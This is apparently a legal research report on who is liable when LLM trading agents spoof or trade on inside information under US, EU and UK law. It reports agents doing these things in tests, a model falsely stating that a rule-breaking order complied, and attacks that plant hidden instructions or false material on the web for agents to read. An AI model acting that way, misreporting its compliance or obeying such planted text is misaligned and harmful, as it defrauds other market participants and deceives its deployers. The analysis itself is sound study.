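Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish decision records or send them all to a regulator, but a weaker reason not to keep them. The firm could hold the records, as it does its emails, until an authority investigating a specific trade asked for them. A provider that wants to hide its model's full reasoning could give the firm an encrypted copy and keep the key, although somebody would have to ensure that the key remained available for five years.

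Some firms will also object, less publicly, because the record could be used against them. According to Diamond and Sheridan, a federal court in New York found in February 2026 that documents a person had obtained from an AI system were not privileged, even if that person later gave them to a lawyer. A firm that keeps full logs must expect opponents in court to ask for them. But a firm without logs could not defend itself if its agent had bought the same shares at 09:32, while the email was still unopened in the inbox.

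## Proving intent under United States law

A complete decision record can show what an LLM agent read and did, but most serious US trading offences also require proof of what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and an agent is not a person. Proving this is hardest when the deployer gave an honest instruction and the agent then did something that would have been a crime if a human trader had done it on purpose.

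### What the government must prove

The main anti-fraud rule for US securities is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, made under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected investors' negligence claim against an accounting firm, holding that the rule requires scienter, which it described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court left open whether recklessness is enough. The federal appeals courts generally accept recklessness, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the defendant knew about or could not have missed. The Supreme Court has never confirmed this, and *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) describes the point as unclear.

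| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Fraud and manipulation in securities, including insider trading | Intent, or recklessness in the lower courts |
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates active trading or moves a price | The purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
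| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud and manipulative schemes in commodity markets | Intent or recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Manipulation of a commodity price | Intent to influence the price |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | A practice that operates as a fraud on a buyer | Negligence |

The ban on spoofing covers futures and similar contracts, so the SEC must use the general provisions to bring a case over spoofing in shares. The CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough for spoofing. A knowing violation is a felony with a maximum sentence of ten years, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the SEC or CFTC only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

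Section 17(a)(3) deserves more attention in the debate about AI. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the SEC need not prove scienter under it. If the first section's spoofing example had happened on a US exchange, the provision might well apply, because the trader sold shares to a buyer misled by the false order, though the SEC would still have to show that somebody was careless.

Under Rule 10b5-1, liability for insider trading depends on whether the trader was aware of the inside information when trading. In the earlier example of the leaked email, reruns suggested only a 29% chance that the email had caused the purchase. That low probability would not be a defence in the United States, because awareness is enough. But the rule was written for traders who can be aware of something. A company also has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision did not know the information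 and the company had reasonable policies against misuse. In the example, an agent bought the shares at 09:32, so no individual made the decision. The firm could argue that all its staff were unaware, and the SEC could reply that the defence is available only where a human decided.

US law normally also requires a breach of duty. A firm that receives a stranger's email by mistake may have no duty to avoid trading on it, so the SEC could lose even if a human had read the email. The SEC's case would be stronger if the sender were a client. It would also be stronger if the email concerned a tender offer (a public offer to buy a company's shares), because a separate rule covers those and requires no breach of duty.

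### How prosecutors proved intent in *Coscia*

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two trading programs and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of trading in copper futures for the federal appeals court in Chicago. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale above the market price, then entered large buy orders at three rising prices just below that offer. After the five contracts sold, it entered sell orders for 184 contracts, bought five back one price step lower and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over the ten weeks, the programs entered more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

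The software's design was central to the prosecution's case. It cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when one of them was partly filled, or when the small orders were completely filled. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy" that would "pump" the market, and the trading records supported his testimony. At the appeal hearing, Ripple called this testimony critical to showing intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

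| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia argued that his orders were real, that anyone could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court distinguished between a trader who cancels an order because of later events and one who never meant it to be filled. It found that the evidence as a whole proved spoofing, even though no single piece necessarily did. The court upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year sentence.

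In *United States v. Smith*, a case against three former JPMorgan traders, the Seventh Circuit confirmed in August 2025 that spoofing counts as fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. Prosecutors can therefore bring a fraud charge alongside a spoofing charge, but they must prove intent for both.

### Why an LLM agent may leave no such proof

Suppose a deployer tells an agent to sell 500 shares at the best price it can get. The agent enters a large buy order, sells the shares and then cancels the buy order. No line of code made it cancel at that moment. Its software includes a tool for cancelling orders, but so does any broker's app. The engineer who connected the tool cannot say whether the buy order was a decoy, and the model provider's engineers don't know about the trade.

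Trading records would be weaker evidence of intent for an LLM agent than they were in *Coscia*, where they helped to show what a man had built his software to do, because they show only what the agent tended to do. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) raises this difficulty for both section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute. Davis Polk partner Joe Hall makes a similar point in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), writing that manipulation law is "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market".

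The timing of the intent is also hard to establish. Spoofing requires that the trader intend to cancel the order when placing it, but an agent that decides once a minute may have had no plan beyond the current step. If an agent placed a buy order and cancelled it after completing a sale, an investigator with a full decision record could replay the step after the order was placed 50 times with the sale completed and 50 times without it. If the agent cancelled the buy order in 47 of the runs with the sale and 5 of the runs without it, the order was probably meant to help the sale. That would be good evidence about the agent, but it would not show what the deployer wanted.

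If a deployer wants to cheat, an LLM agent can be more incriminating than a conventional program. Yadav expected automation to make familiar kinds of manipulation easier to prove, because investigators could read the design in the code. A prompt is easier to read than code, so a jury can understand it without a programmer's explanation.

### The routes to a person or company

If nobody had the required intent, the government can try to hold a person or company liable for what the LLM agent did. An employer is normally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, and the Commodity Exchange Act has its own provision to this effect. Both rules assume that a legal agent is a person. The American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an LLM agent's order is the deployer's own act, like an order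 typed on a keyboard, but the software contributes no intent.

A company's scienter, or guilty state of mind, normally comes from its staff. Some appeals courts let investors sue a company without first naming the guilty employee, but someone there must still have had scienter. Control-person liability makes whoever controls a violator liable too, subject to a good-faith defence. Both this liability and the SEC's statutory power to punish a broker for failing to supervise require that another person broke the law. FINRA's supervision rule and the CFTC's Regulation 166.3, which covers firms registered with the CFTC, have no such requirement, so a regulator can enforce them even if nobody committed fraud.

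The table applies these routes to four cases.

| Route | Deployer ordered the abuse | Deployer ignored warnings | Nobody foresaw it | Customer misused a supplied agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Yes | Only if carrying on reveals a purpose | No | Customer yes, supplier no |
| Recklessness | Not needed | Yes, where the offence allows it | Only if deployment itself was reckless | Supplier, after clear warnings |
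| Attribution to the principal | Deployer's act and intent | Deployer's act, but no intent from the agent | Deployer's act, but no intent | Customer's act and intent |
| Corporate scienter | Through whoever gave the order | Through whoever knew of the warnings | No | Supplier, only through staff who knew |
| Control person | The employer, unless it acted in good faith | The employer, if the employee broke the law | No, as no person broke the law | Usually not, as suppliers do not control customers |
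| Failure to supervise | Yes, for a regulated firm | Yes, for a regulated firm | Yes, under FINRA or CFTC rules, if supervision was poor | Broker, for its own systems |

### When the deployer ordered the abuse

Intent is easiest to prove when a trader tells an agent to display large buy orders until the trader's shares are sold and then cancel them. The instruction is evidence of the trader's intent, as Park's testimony was in *Coscia*. A federal statute also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so a defendant gains little by arguing that the software placed the orders.

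In practice, the government may have trouble finding the instruction, which a regulated firm may have kept but a private customer may have deleted. A careful manipulator could also write something vaguer, such as "use the order book creatively". The government would then need other evidence, such as earlier drafts of the prompt, or the deployer's decision to keep one version after seeing it spoof and discard another that traded legitimately.

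### When the deployer saw warning signs

Suppose an agent's first suspicious cancellation raises an alert on 2 March, and a compliance officer emails the head of the desk about the pattern on 9 March. The desk keeps the agent running until 30 March because it is making money. The orders after 9 March are much easier to prosecute than the earlier ones.

A single alert proves little about a manager's intent. In the earlier example of a broker's surveillance, only 10 of 1,010 alerts were true, so a manager who assumed that any one alert was false would usually be right. But a manager who lets the trading continue after an analyst's written finding, or after 20 alerts for the same sequence of orders, could well be reckless under Rule 10b-5 or Rule 180.1.

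In the CFTC's view, recklessness does not satisfy the spoofing statute. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) suggests relying on wilful blindness instead. Under this approach, a court could find wilful blindness if a trader suspects spoofing because an AI agent keeps placing and cancelling orders, and then fails to monitor or limit it. But the Supreme Court's test, which Bathaee cites, requires deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. Switching off alerts would probably qualify, but leaving them unread might not. Even if a prosecutor proves wilful blindness, it normally substitutes for knowledge, and the spoofing statute requires intent. The prosecutor would still have to persuade the jury that a trader who knew what the agent was doing and kept it running wanted that conduct to continue.

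A large firm may also be able to argue that no single employee knew enough to have the required intent. The compliance officer may know about the cancellations but not the profits, while the trader knows about the profits but never sees the alerts. Courts are reluctant to find intent by combining what two employees innocently knew. The 9 March email weakens this defence because it showed the whole pattern to one person with the power to stop the agent.

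### When nobody foresaw the conduct

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) describes a hypothetical small trading firm that instructs its agent to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress expressly banned spoofing in 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and spoofs widely. Peterson and Nolette think the firm's staff were negligent at worst, which is not enough for a conviction. They add that constitutional due process generally rules out imprisoning people for acts they neither directed nor knew about.

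The firm escapes liability because no human intended to cancel the orders. The agent's mistake about the law doesn't protect the firm, since the statute requires an intent to cancel, not knowledge that spoofing is illegal. A human spoofer who had read the same outdated text would still be guilty.

A court could still find recklessness if deploying the agent was itself an extreme departure from ordinary care. This argument is stronger for insider trading than for spoofing. Researchers have warned publicly since 2023 that models may trade on a tip, and the teams of agents tested by Onyame and colleagues did so in 68% of runs. A firm that gave a similar team access to its deal emails without first testing the agents would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Firms have had less warning about unprompted spoofing. When given honest tasks, the two Claude models tested by Nandi and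 colleagues triggered alerts only for self-matches.

*Artificial Insider* (2026) advises firms to adopt specific policies on insider trading by AI, partly because software does not face the social pressure and criminal penalties that restrain people. Such policies would also help a firm answer a charge of recklessness and claim the company defence under Rule 10b5-1.

Regulated firms can still face penalties for poor controls. The SEC did not have to prove fraud when it fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 under the Market Access Rule, after a faulty program flooded the market with orders. A private customer has no supervisory duties. If the customer only told an LLM agent to "sell at the best price", the SEC would struggle to prove even negligence, and there may be nobody to punish.

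### When a customer misuses a supplied agent

A customer who orders a broker's in-app agent to spoof is in the same position as any other deployer who orders abuse. It is harder to decide whether the broker or model provider is also liable. Robinhood's disclosures treat an agent's investment decisions as the user's, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), but a contract cannot determine who had criminal intent.

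A criminal charge of aiding or conspiracy requires deliberate participation, and Just Security notes that passive involvement or mere knowledge is not enough. The prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar shows how hard this is to prove. Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, the British trader who admitted spoofing before the 2010 flash crash. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. A company that supplies a general-purpose model to millions is further removed from any particular trade than Thakkar, who built a tool for one customer.

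The SEC has an easier test in civil cases, since it can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to a violation. The result may depend on who received the prompt. If a customer asks an in-app agent to keep a large bid in the book until a sale goes through, then withdraw it, the broker's systems may store the prompt. Staff who read it and leave the account open would have trouble denying that they knew about the plan. If the customer uses an outside agent, the model provider may be the only company that received the prompt.

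Safeguards are also relevant to the supplier's state of mind. A provider looks careful if its model usually refuses to spoof, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in all 240 rounds of one test, but not if the provider keeps selling an agent unchanged after repeated reports of spoofing.

### Whether the law should still depend on intent

Bathaee argues more broadly that intent tests fail when an opaque system acts on its own, because its conduct may reveal nothing about what its designer or user wanted. In one example, a neural network has market data, a Twitter account and the goal of making a profit. It learns to repost news before and after its trades, and to place orders and withdraw them. A share crashes, the network profits and investors sue. Its creator can truthfully say that nobody designed it to mislead anyone.

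The argument is convincing for honest deployers but weaker for dishonest ones, who have to express their wishes somewhere. Investigators can also remove an input and rerun an LLM agent's decision, which makes these agents less opaque than Bathaee's "strong" black boxes, whose decisions nobody can analyse even afterwards.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design and use the program would have to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that tests of actual intent exist largely to protect human freedom, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful conduct, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. They also think nobody should owe a lower duty of care merely for replacing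 a human agent with an AI one.

People would still face the penalties, however, and fear of being penalized could drive honest firms out of market making. The presumption also fits spoofing poorly. A market maker can foresee that it will cancel nearly every quote, but it is willing to trade on each one until it does. Presuming that its agent intended every foreseeable cancellation would erase the distinction on which *Coscia* rests.

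Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes based on how it behaves, for example whether it persists in pursuing a goal. They would then attribute that conduct to people or institutions without making the agent a legal person. According to Jones Walker, these could include developers, deployers, integrators and users. This approach could supply the missing intent in a civil case against a firm. In a criminal case, it would face the due-process objection that Peterson and Nolette raise, because the person going to prison would still not have had the guilty mind.

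Legal personhood for the agent would help even less. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through humans who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent with no such human behind it would remain beyond the reach of the law whatever its legal status. *Algorithms Acting Badly* places responsibility on the corporations that design and run algorithms, an approach that suits a bank's agent better than a private customer's.

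*Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (Fletcher, 2021) goes furthest, proposing to replace the scienter requirement for manipulation with a test of the harm an algorithm does to the market. This would remove the incentive to use software to escape liability. But harm is an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. The thousand customers in the earlier example pushed a share up by 10% with honest orders, while the spoofer in the first section made €10 and barely moved the price. A harm test would also need to describe the forbidden conduct, as Europe's effect-based rules already do.

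Another approach is to prevent the offence by designing agents to obey the law themselves, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. A deployer who tested for this would have evidence of reasonable care. But obedience is hard to guarantee. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted an order that would have broken a price limit, while its output stated that the order complied with every rule.

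### What negligence and strict liability would cost lawful traders

Under strict liability, the deployer pays whenever the agent commits the forbidden act, however careful the deployer was. Suppose a market-making agent earns $200 a day and produces a spoofing pattern by accident on one day in 1,000. If a firm cannot pay more than its capital, its expected daily cost is:

expected cost = probability of a violation × the smaller of the penalty and the firm's capital

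| Firm's capital | Penalty | Expected cost per day | Does the agent still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $100 | Yes, but half the income is gone |
| $10 million | $1 million | $1,000 | No |
| $50,000 | $1 million | $50 | Yes |

The $1 million penalty drives out the firm that could compensate its victims, while the firm that could not stays in the market. Yadav raises this objection to strict liability in automated markets, warning that traders who might be ruined by a minor error have a reason to gamble. Requiring firms to hold capital or insurance would reduce the problem but make it harder for small firms to enter the market, which is one of Bathaee's objections.

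Both also argue that strict liability works only if firms can predict the harm. Yadav gives the example of a toy manufacturer, which can expect perhaps 5% of its toys to be defective and set money aside. Deployers of LLM agents may also be able to estimate how often their agents will commit violations. A firm that simulates 3,000 trading days without a violation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one day in 1,000, provided the simulation resembles the market. The firm would find it harder to predict how other traders' software will react, and that reaction may cause most of the damage.

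The forbidden act is also hard to define. Enforcing a law that punished a pattern of orders regardless of intent would require a far better detector than the one Nandi and colleagues trained, which flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate market maker.

Negligence costs lawful traders less than strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable precautions does not pay for the accidents that still happen. But it is uncertain what counts as reasonable. Yadav points out that a lenient standard encourages risky trading, while a demanding one creates more potential cases than regulators can pursue. Bathaee would use negligence for most autonomous systems but hold the deployer liable regardless of care in dangerous settings, including highly interconnected markets. Most share and futures trading takes place in such markets, so Bathaee's scheme would bring back much of the strict liability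 it was meant to avoid.

Civil negligence seems the better standard for regulated firms, which would be expected to test their agents, set hard limits and keep a record of the agents' decisions. Criminal penalties should continue to require intent. Private customers cannot run thousands of simulations, so the duty of care would have to fall mainly on whoever supplies their agent. Ayres and Balkin propose something similar for anyone who hosts an AI program for others. The law could also impose a limited form of strict liability, requiring the deployer to return the agent's gain but not to pay a penalty. This would cost honest traders little, but it would be a weak deterrent.

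### Proposals for Congress and the absence of cases

Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislators could lower the mental state required for some crimes to gross negligence or negligence. They could also extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which executives can be guilty of minor food and drug offences without personal fault. Davis Polk reports that Hall, in another article in the series, urges Congress to act promptly and avoid the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that regulators took to crypto. According to Orrick, the House Democrats who wrote to the SEC in June 2026 asked whether existing securities laws were sufficient and asked for an answer by 31 July.

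As of early December 2026, the SEC, the CFTC and the Justice Department do not appear to have brought a public case over an LLM agent's own trading. In July, LexBlog described liability for such trading as unclear until the CFTC issued further guidance or brought enforcement actions. The SEC's best-known AI cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions in March 2024, concerned false claims about using AI.

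The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents have behaved well. Robinhood opened to outside agents only in May 2026, and prosecutors did not indict Coscia until October 2014 for trading he did in 2011. They will probably start with a deployer who asked for the abuse in the prompt, since that case is the easiest to prove. A conviction there would not settle who is responsible when an agent cheats without being told to.

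## Establishing liability under European Union and United Kingdom law

An authority in the EU or the UK can penalise manipulation without proving that anybody planned it, because the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) defines most manipulation by the signals that orders give to the market. MAR's rules on insider dealing fit an LLM trading agent less well, because they are written for a person who holds inside information and decides to trade.

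### Manipulation defined by its signals

Article 12(1)(a) of MAR, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Behaviour is exempt only if the trader establishes both a legitimate reason for it and conformity with a market practice that the national authority has formally accepted. Article 12(2)(c) applies the definition to orders and cancellations by any means of trading, expressly including algorithmic and high-frequency strategies.

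*Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (Cornerstone Research, 2024) explains that neither the EU nor the UK has a specific spoofing offence. Authorities therefore treat spoofing as manipulation under Article 12(1)(a), where intent to cancel is not a formal element. In the first section's spoofing example, the authority would have to show that the order for 5,000 shares signalled demand that did not exist.

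The effect-based wording could also cover careless trading. MAR treats trades that leave the shares with the same owner as an indicator of manipulation, and the Claude models that Nandi and colleagues tested sometimes traded against their own orders. Such trades do not prove manipulation, but a firm whose agent made them every day could not defend itself simply by saying that nobody had arranged them.

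### How intention came back in a British case

In 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's case against Diego Urra, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez and Poojan Sheth, three traders at Mizuho International. In June and July 2016 they had placed large orders for Italian government bond futures on the opposite side of the market from smaller, genuine orders. The FCA pleaded figures comparing their large orders with those of other participants (*Lopez Gonzalez, Sheth, Urra v The FCA*).

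| Measure | The three traders | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders partly or fully executed | 1.5% | 72.28% |
| Large orders placed at the best price or better | 1.93% | 80.34% |

The FCA argued that it did not have to show that the traders knew they were committing market abuse, or that they were dishonest or reckless. Those questions mattered to the bans and the size of the fines. According to Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, the tribunal held that the test has both objective and subjective elements. The signal was false if it differed from the trader's actual intention.

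The traders said they had been hedging ahead of client business or probing for hidden demand. The tribunal accepted that such strategies can be legitimate but found the explanations implausible in this case, for example when a trader had placed a large order after hours in a thin market. The hearing took place more than eight years after the trading, and no messages or notes from 2016 supported the traders' account. The tribunal relied mainly on the trading data. It confirmed all three bans, and the FCA puts the final fines at £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600.

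With an LLM agent, a tribunal would first have to decide whose intention counts. If the deployer told the agent only to sell 500 shares and the agent also placed an order to buy 5,000, the buy order misrepresented the deployer's intention, even though the deployer did not know about it. In the US, that lack of knowledge would defeat a spoofing charge against the deployer.

Liability is harder to establish when a fund lets its agent choose what to buy, because the fund has no view about any particular order. A tribunal could instead look at what the agent was doing. Replaying the agent's decision with and without the completed sale, as in the earlier US example, would give good evidence of the order's purpose. However, no European court appears to have decided whether an agent's purpose can make a signal false.

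### Where knowledge still matters

Article 12(1)(c) prohibits spreading false or misleading information only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading. The same test applies to false inputs to a benchmark, such as an interest rate on which contracts depend. If an agent posts an invented takeover story on social media, the authority must show that the deployer knew or should have known that the story was false. This should not be difficult to show against a firm that let its agent publish unchecked claims about shares, but it would be harder against a private customer who did not realise the agent could post.

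Article 8(4) contains a similar test for insider dealing. The prohibition covers people who obtain inside information as directors or shareholders, through their work or through crime, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. Under MAR's recitals, authorities should consider what a normal and reasonable person would have known in the circumstances.

### The presumption in *Spector Photo Group*

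Article 8(1) defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to trade. The leading case on "using" arose under an earlier directive. Spector, a listed Belgian company, was buying its own shares for a staff option scheme. In August 2003 one of its managers, Chris Van Raemdonck, bought 19,773 shares for the company at an average of €9.97. Spector then published news about its results and commercial policy, and by the end of the year the share price was €12.50. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and Van Raemdonck €20,000. Both objected that the regulator had not shown they bought because of the unpublished results.

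The European Court of Justice held in *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck v CBFA* (2009) that trading while in possession of inside information implies using it, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. MAR's recitals now repeat this rule. According to William Fry, the UK regulator of the time took the view after the judgment that it could prove insider dealing without evidence of a person's intention.

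The court justified the presumption partly by how people trade. It reasoned that a transaction results from a series of decisions, so in principle the person trading cannot be unaware of it, and information that person has must have played a role. Only part of this reasoning applies to an LLM agent. Text in the agent's context may well have influenced the order, but the deployer may have been unaware of both the text and the trade, so a defendant could argue that half the basis for the presumption is missing.

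Reruns are more useful in Europe, where the firm has a chance to rebut, than in the United States, where awareness of the information is enough. In the earlier example of the leaked email, the firm could point out that the agent would probably have bought anyway. But the court wrote that information plays a role, not that it is decisive, and the email probably played a role because it raised the chance of a purchase by 16 percentage points. The firm would have a much better defence if several hundred reruns showed no difference with and without the email.

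### Whether a firm possesses what only its agent has read

No employee had read the leaked email when the agent bought the shares. MAR does not define possession, and three readings are possible.

| The firm possesses... | Agent reads the email and buys | Email is unopened and a human trader buys |
|---|---|---|
| only what its staff have read | No possession | No possession |
| everything on its systems | Possession | Possession, so the presumption threatens an honest trade |
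| what its staff or its agents have read | Possession | No possession |

The last reading gives the most sensible results. It has some support in the text, because Article 9(1) implies that a company can possess information that the person who decided on the trade did not have. But Article 9(1) refers only to natural persons when it describes who decides and who influences the decision, and courts are cautious about stretching rules that carry heavy penalties.

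Under Article 9(1), a company escapes the presumption that it used inside information if effective internal arrangements kept the information from the natural person who made the trading decision and from anyone who influenced it. A firm could claim that it meets this condition whenever software decides, since no natural person with the information was involved. The better answer is that the arrangements were not effective if they let the information reach the software. Otherwise any firm could avoid the prohibition by handing its trading to an agent. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding automated systems to the article.

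If the firm did possess the information, MAR would be stricter than US law in this case. It does not require a breach of duty, so the firm can be liable for using the contents of a stranger's misdirected email if it ought to have recognised them as inside information.

The email does not have to mention a merger either. According to Lewis Silkin's *CJEU confirms insider list notifications can constitute inside information* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that news of someone being on an insider list and unable to trade can itself be inside information, even if the reason is not given. The case was between the Swedish regulator and Carnegie, a bank that held a company's shares as collateral. Information that later proves wrong can also qualify if it was credible at the time. The ruling does not bind British courts, but it gives EU firms a further reason to use neutral wording in messages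 that block an agent's orders.

Agents may also have more time to come across inside information before it is published. Since June 2026, EU companies no longer have to publish inside information about the intermediate steps of a long process such as merger talks. Annunziata (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Abuse Regulation* that the definition of inside information for the trading ban has not changed. A draft agreement can therefore stay confidential for longer while trading on it remains illegal.

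### Fines, crimes and the people behind a company

Most MAR cases are administrative, meaning a regulator imposes a fine or ban that a court or tribunal can review. EU countries must allow maximum fines of at least €5 million for individuals and €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for companies. They must also allow fines of at least three times the profit. National law can add a fault requirement. Germany, for example, fines manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly negligent.

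Criminal liability requires a guilty mind. A 2014 EU directive requires member states, except Denmark, to criminalise serious, intentional insider dealing and market manipulation, with maximum sentences of at least four years. In the UK, which has its own offences, only an individual can commit criminal insider dealing, and only if they know the information is inside information. The UK offence of creating a misleading impression requires intent to create that impression. If an agent spoofs and nobody wanted or expected it to, there is therefore normally no crime.

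Administrative liability can extend from a company to its staff. Under Articles 8(5) and 12(4), the prohibitions also apply, in accordance with national law, to natural persons who participate in the decision to trade for the company. A trader who approves an agent's order clearly participates. It is doubtful whether someone participates by writing standing instructions in January that lead to an order in March.

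The recitals protect a company whose employees committed market abuse on its behalf if it took all reasonable measures to prevent the abuse. They mention only "natural persons", so a careful firm might not be protected when an LLM agent, rather than a human trader, commits the abuse. A court might extend the protection by analogy, and there is a good case for this because the firm's precautions deserve the same credit either way.

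The UK's senior managers regime is another way to hold an individual liable. Each senior manager of an authorised firm has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can penalise a manager if the firm broke a rule in the area that manager was responsible for and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA must prove this, but need not show that the manager knew about the order or took part in the decision. The manager's best defence would be records of tests, limits and responses to alerts. The regime suits LLM agents because liability depends on how the manager ran the business. It does not apply to private customers or to model providers that are not authorised firms. The EU has no general equivalent, although Ireland introduced a similar regime in 2024.

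### The four cases under European rules

| Case | Administrative penalty | Criminal liability | Main difference from US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer ordered the abuse | Yes, even for an attempt | Yes | Small |
| Deployer ignored warnings | Probably, including for manipulative orders before the warnings | Only if ignoring them reveals intent, or recklessness where that is enough | No need to prove recklessness |
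| Nobody foresaw it | Probably for manipulation; unsettled for insider dealing | No | US spoofing and fraud charges would probably fail |
| Customer used another company's agent | The customer; the supplier if it collaborated in the abuse | Whoever had the required intent | The customer may be liable without intent |

MAR can apply to a deployer who orders market abuse even if the agent refuses. Article 15 prohibits attempted manipulation, and the recitals give the example of an instruction to trade that nobody acts on. A deployer who told Claude Sonnet 5.5 to spoof and received a refusal might already have attempted manipulation.

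A warning affects the consequences of a breach more than whether there was one. In the earlier example, a European authority could also take action over the orders the agent sent before the compliance officer's email. It could treat the firm's failure to heed the email as a reason for a larger fine or for action against the senior manager.

US law and MAR differ most where nobody foresaw the conduct. Peterson and Nolette's imaginary firm, whose agent spoofed because it had read an outdated statute, would probably escape conviction in the United States but would probably have breached Article 15 of MAR. It could also face a separate penalty under RTS 6 if its testing was poor. MAR is harsher on a private customer who asked an agent to "sell at the best price" and had no means of testing it. An authority can take the degree of responsibility into account, and a warning would often be the fairest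 outcome.

### Manipulating the data that models read

An attacker can profit from other people's agents without placing a deceptive order. The AFM cites an analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems, which found that the systems often relied on user-written sites such as Reddit and YouTube. Someone who plants false material on such sites may indirectly influence trading models. The AFM's wider reading of "any other behaviour" in Article 12 would cover this if the false material gives false signals and materially affects prices.

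Much of the problem needs no new reading.

| What the attacker does | Provision that fits best | Role of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a false takeover story for agents to find | Article 12(1)(c), on spreading information | Knew or ought to have known |
| Hides an instruction to buy a share in a web page, invisible to people | Article 12(1)(b), on deception or contrivance that affects a price | No express test, but a contrivance implies a purpose |
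| Corrupts material from which a company will later train a model | Article 12(1)(a) or (b), if an effect on prices is likely | No express test |

MAR already covers false information on websites, blogs and social media. A hidden instruction such as "buy this share" is neither true nor false, but it fits the words "any other form of deception or contrivance" well. Whether MAR covers corrupted training material is doubtful, because months may pass before the model trades, and the authority would struggle to show that a particular price movement was likely.

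If Article 12(1)(a) were read broadly, an authority could use it against a blogger whose honest mistake misled thousands of agents, because it contains no knowledge test. The legislators put that test into Article 12(1)(c), presumably to protect such people, and authorities should not be able to avoid it by relying on the words "any other behaviour" in Article 12(1)(a). Reserving the broad reading for deliberate interference with data would prevent this. It would also give defendants fairer notice, which matters because the Court of Justice accepts that administrative fines can be criminal in nature under human rights law.

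The deployer of a deceived agent can also be at risk of liability. If a planted instruction makes the agent spoof, the misleading order still comes from the deployer's account. The attacker is the obvious target for enforcement, but may be anonymous or abroad.

### Whether self-learning traders escape the rules

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that existing law falls short when autonomous traders with opaque reasoning learn to manipulate or collude. A related paper, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, adds that such traders are hard to detect, that their opacity makes it harder to attribute liability, and that wrongdoers do not bear the full cost of the harm.

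For spoofing, MAR's wording answers the objection well. An authority can compare an agent's orders with the rest of the market, as the FCA did with the Mizuho traders, without understanding how the model works internally. The deployer is also still a person covered by the prohibition. The British tribunal's subjective element weakens this answer, but trading data and reruns can often supply the missing evidence.

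The argument is much stronger for collusion without contact. The colluding traders that Dou and colleagues studied ordered less than competing traders would, and a smaller order gives no obviously false signal. Article 12(2)(a) covers people who collaborate to secure a dominant position, but these traders never collaborated. An authority could claim that together they secured an artificial price, and it would not have to prove intent. But it would then have to tell each firm that trading too little was an offence, and no firm could know in advance how much it had to trade.

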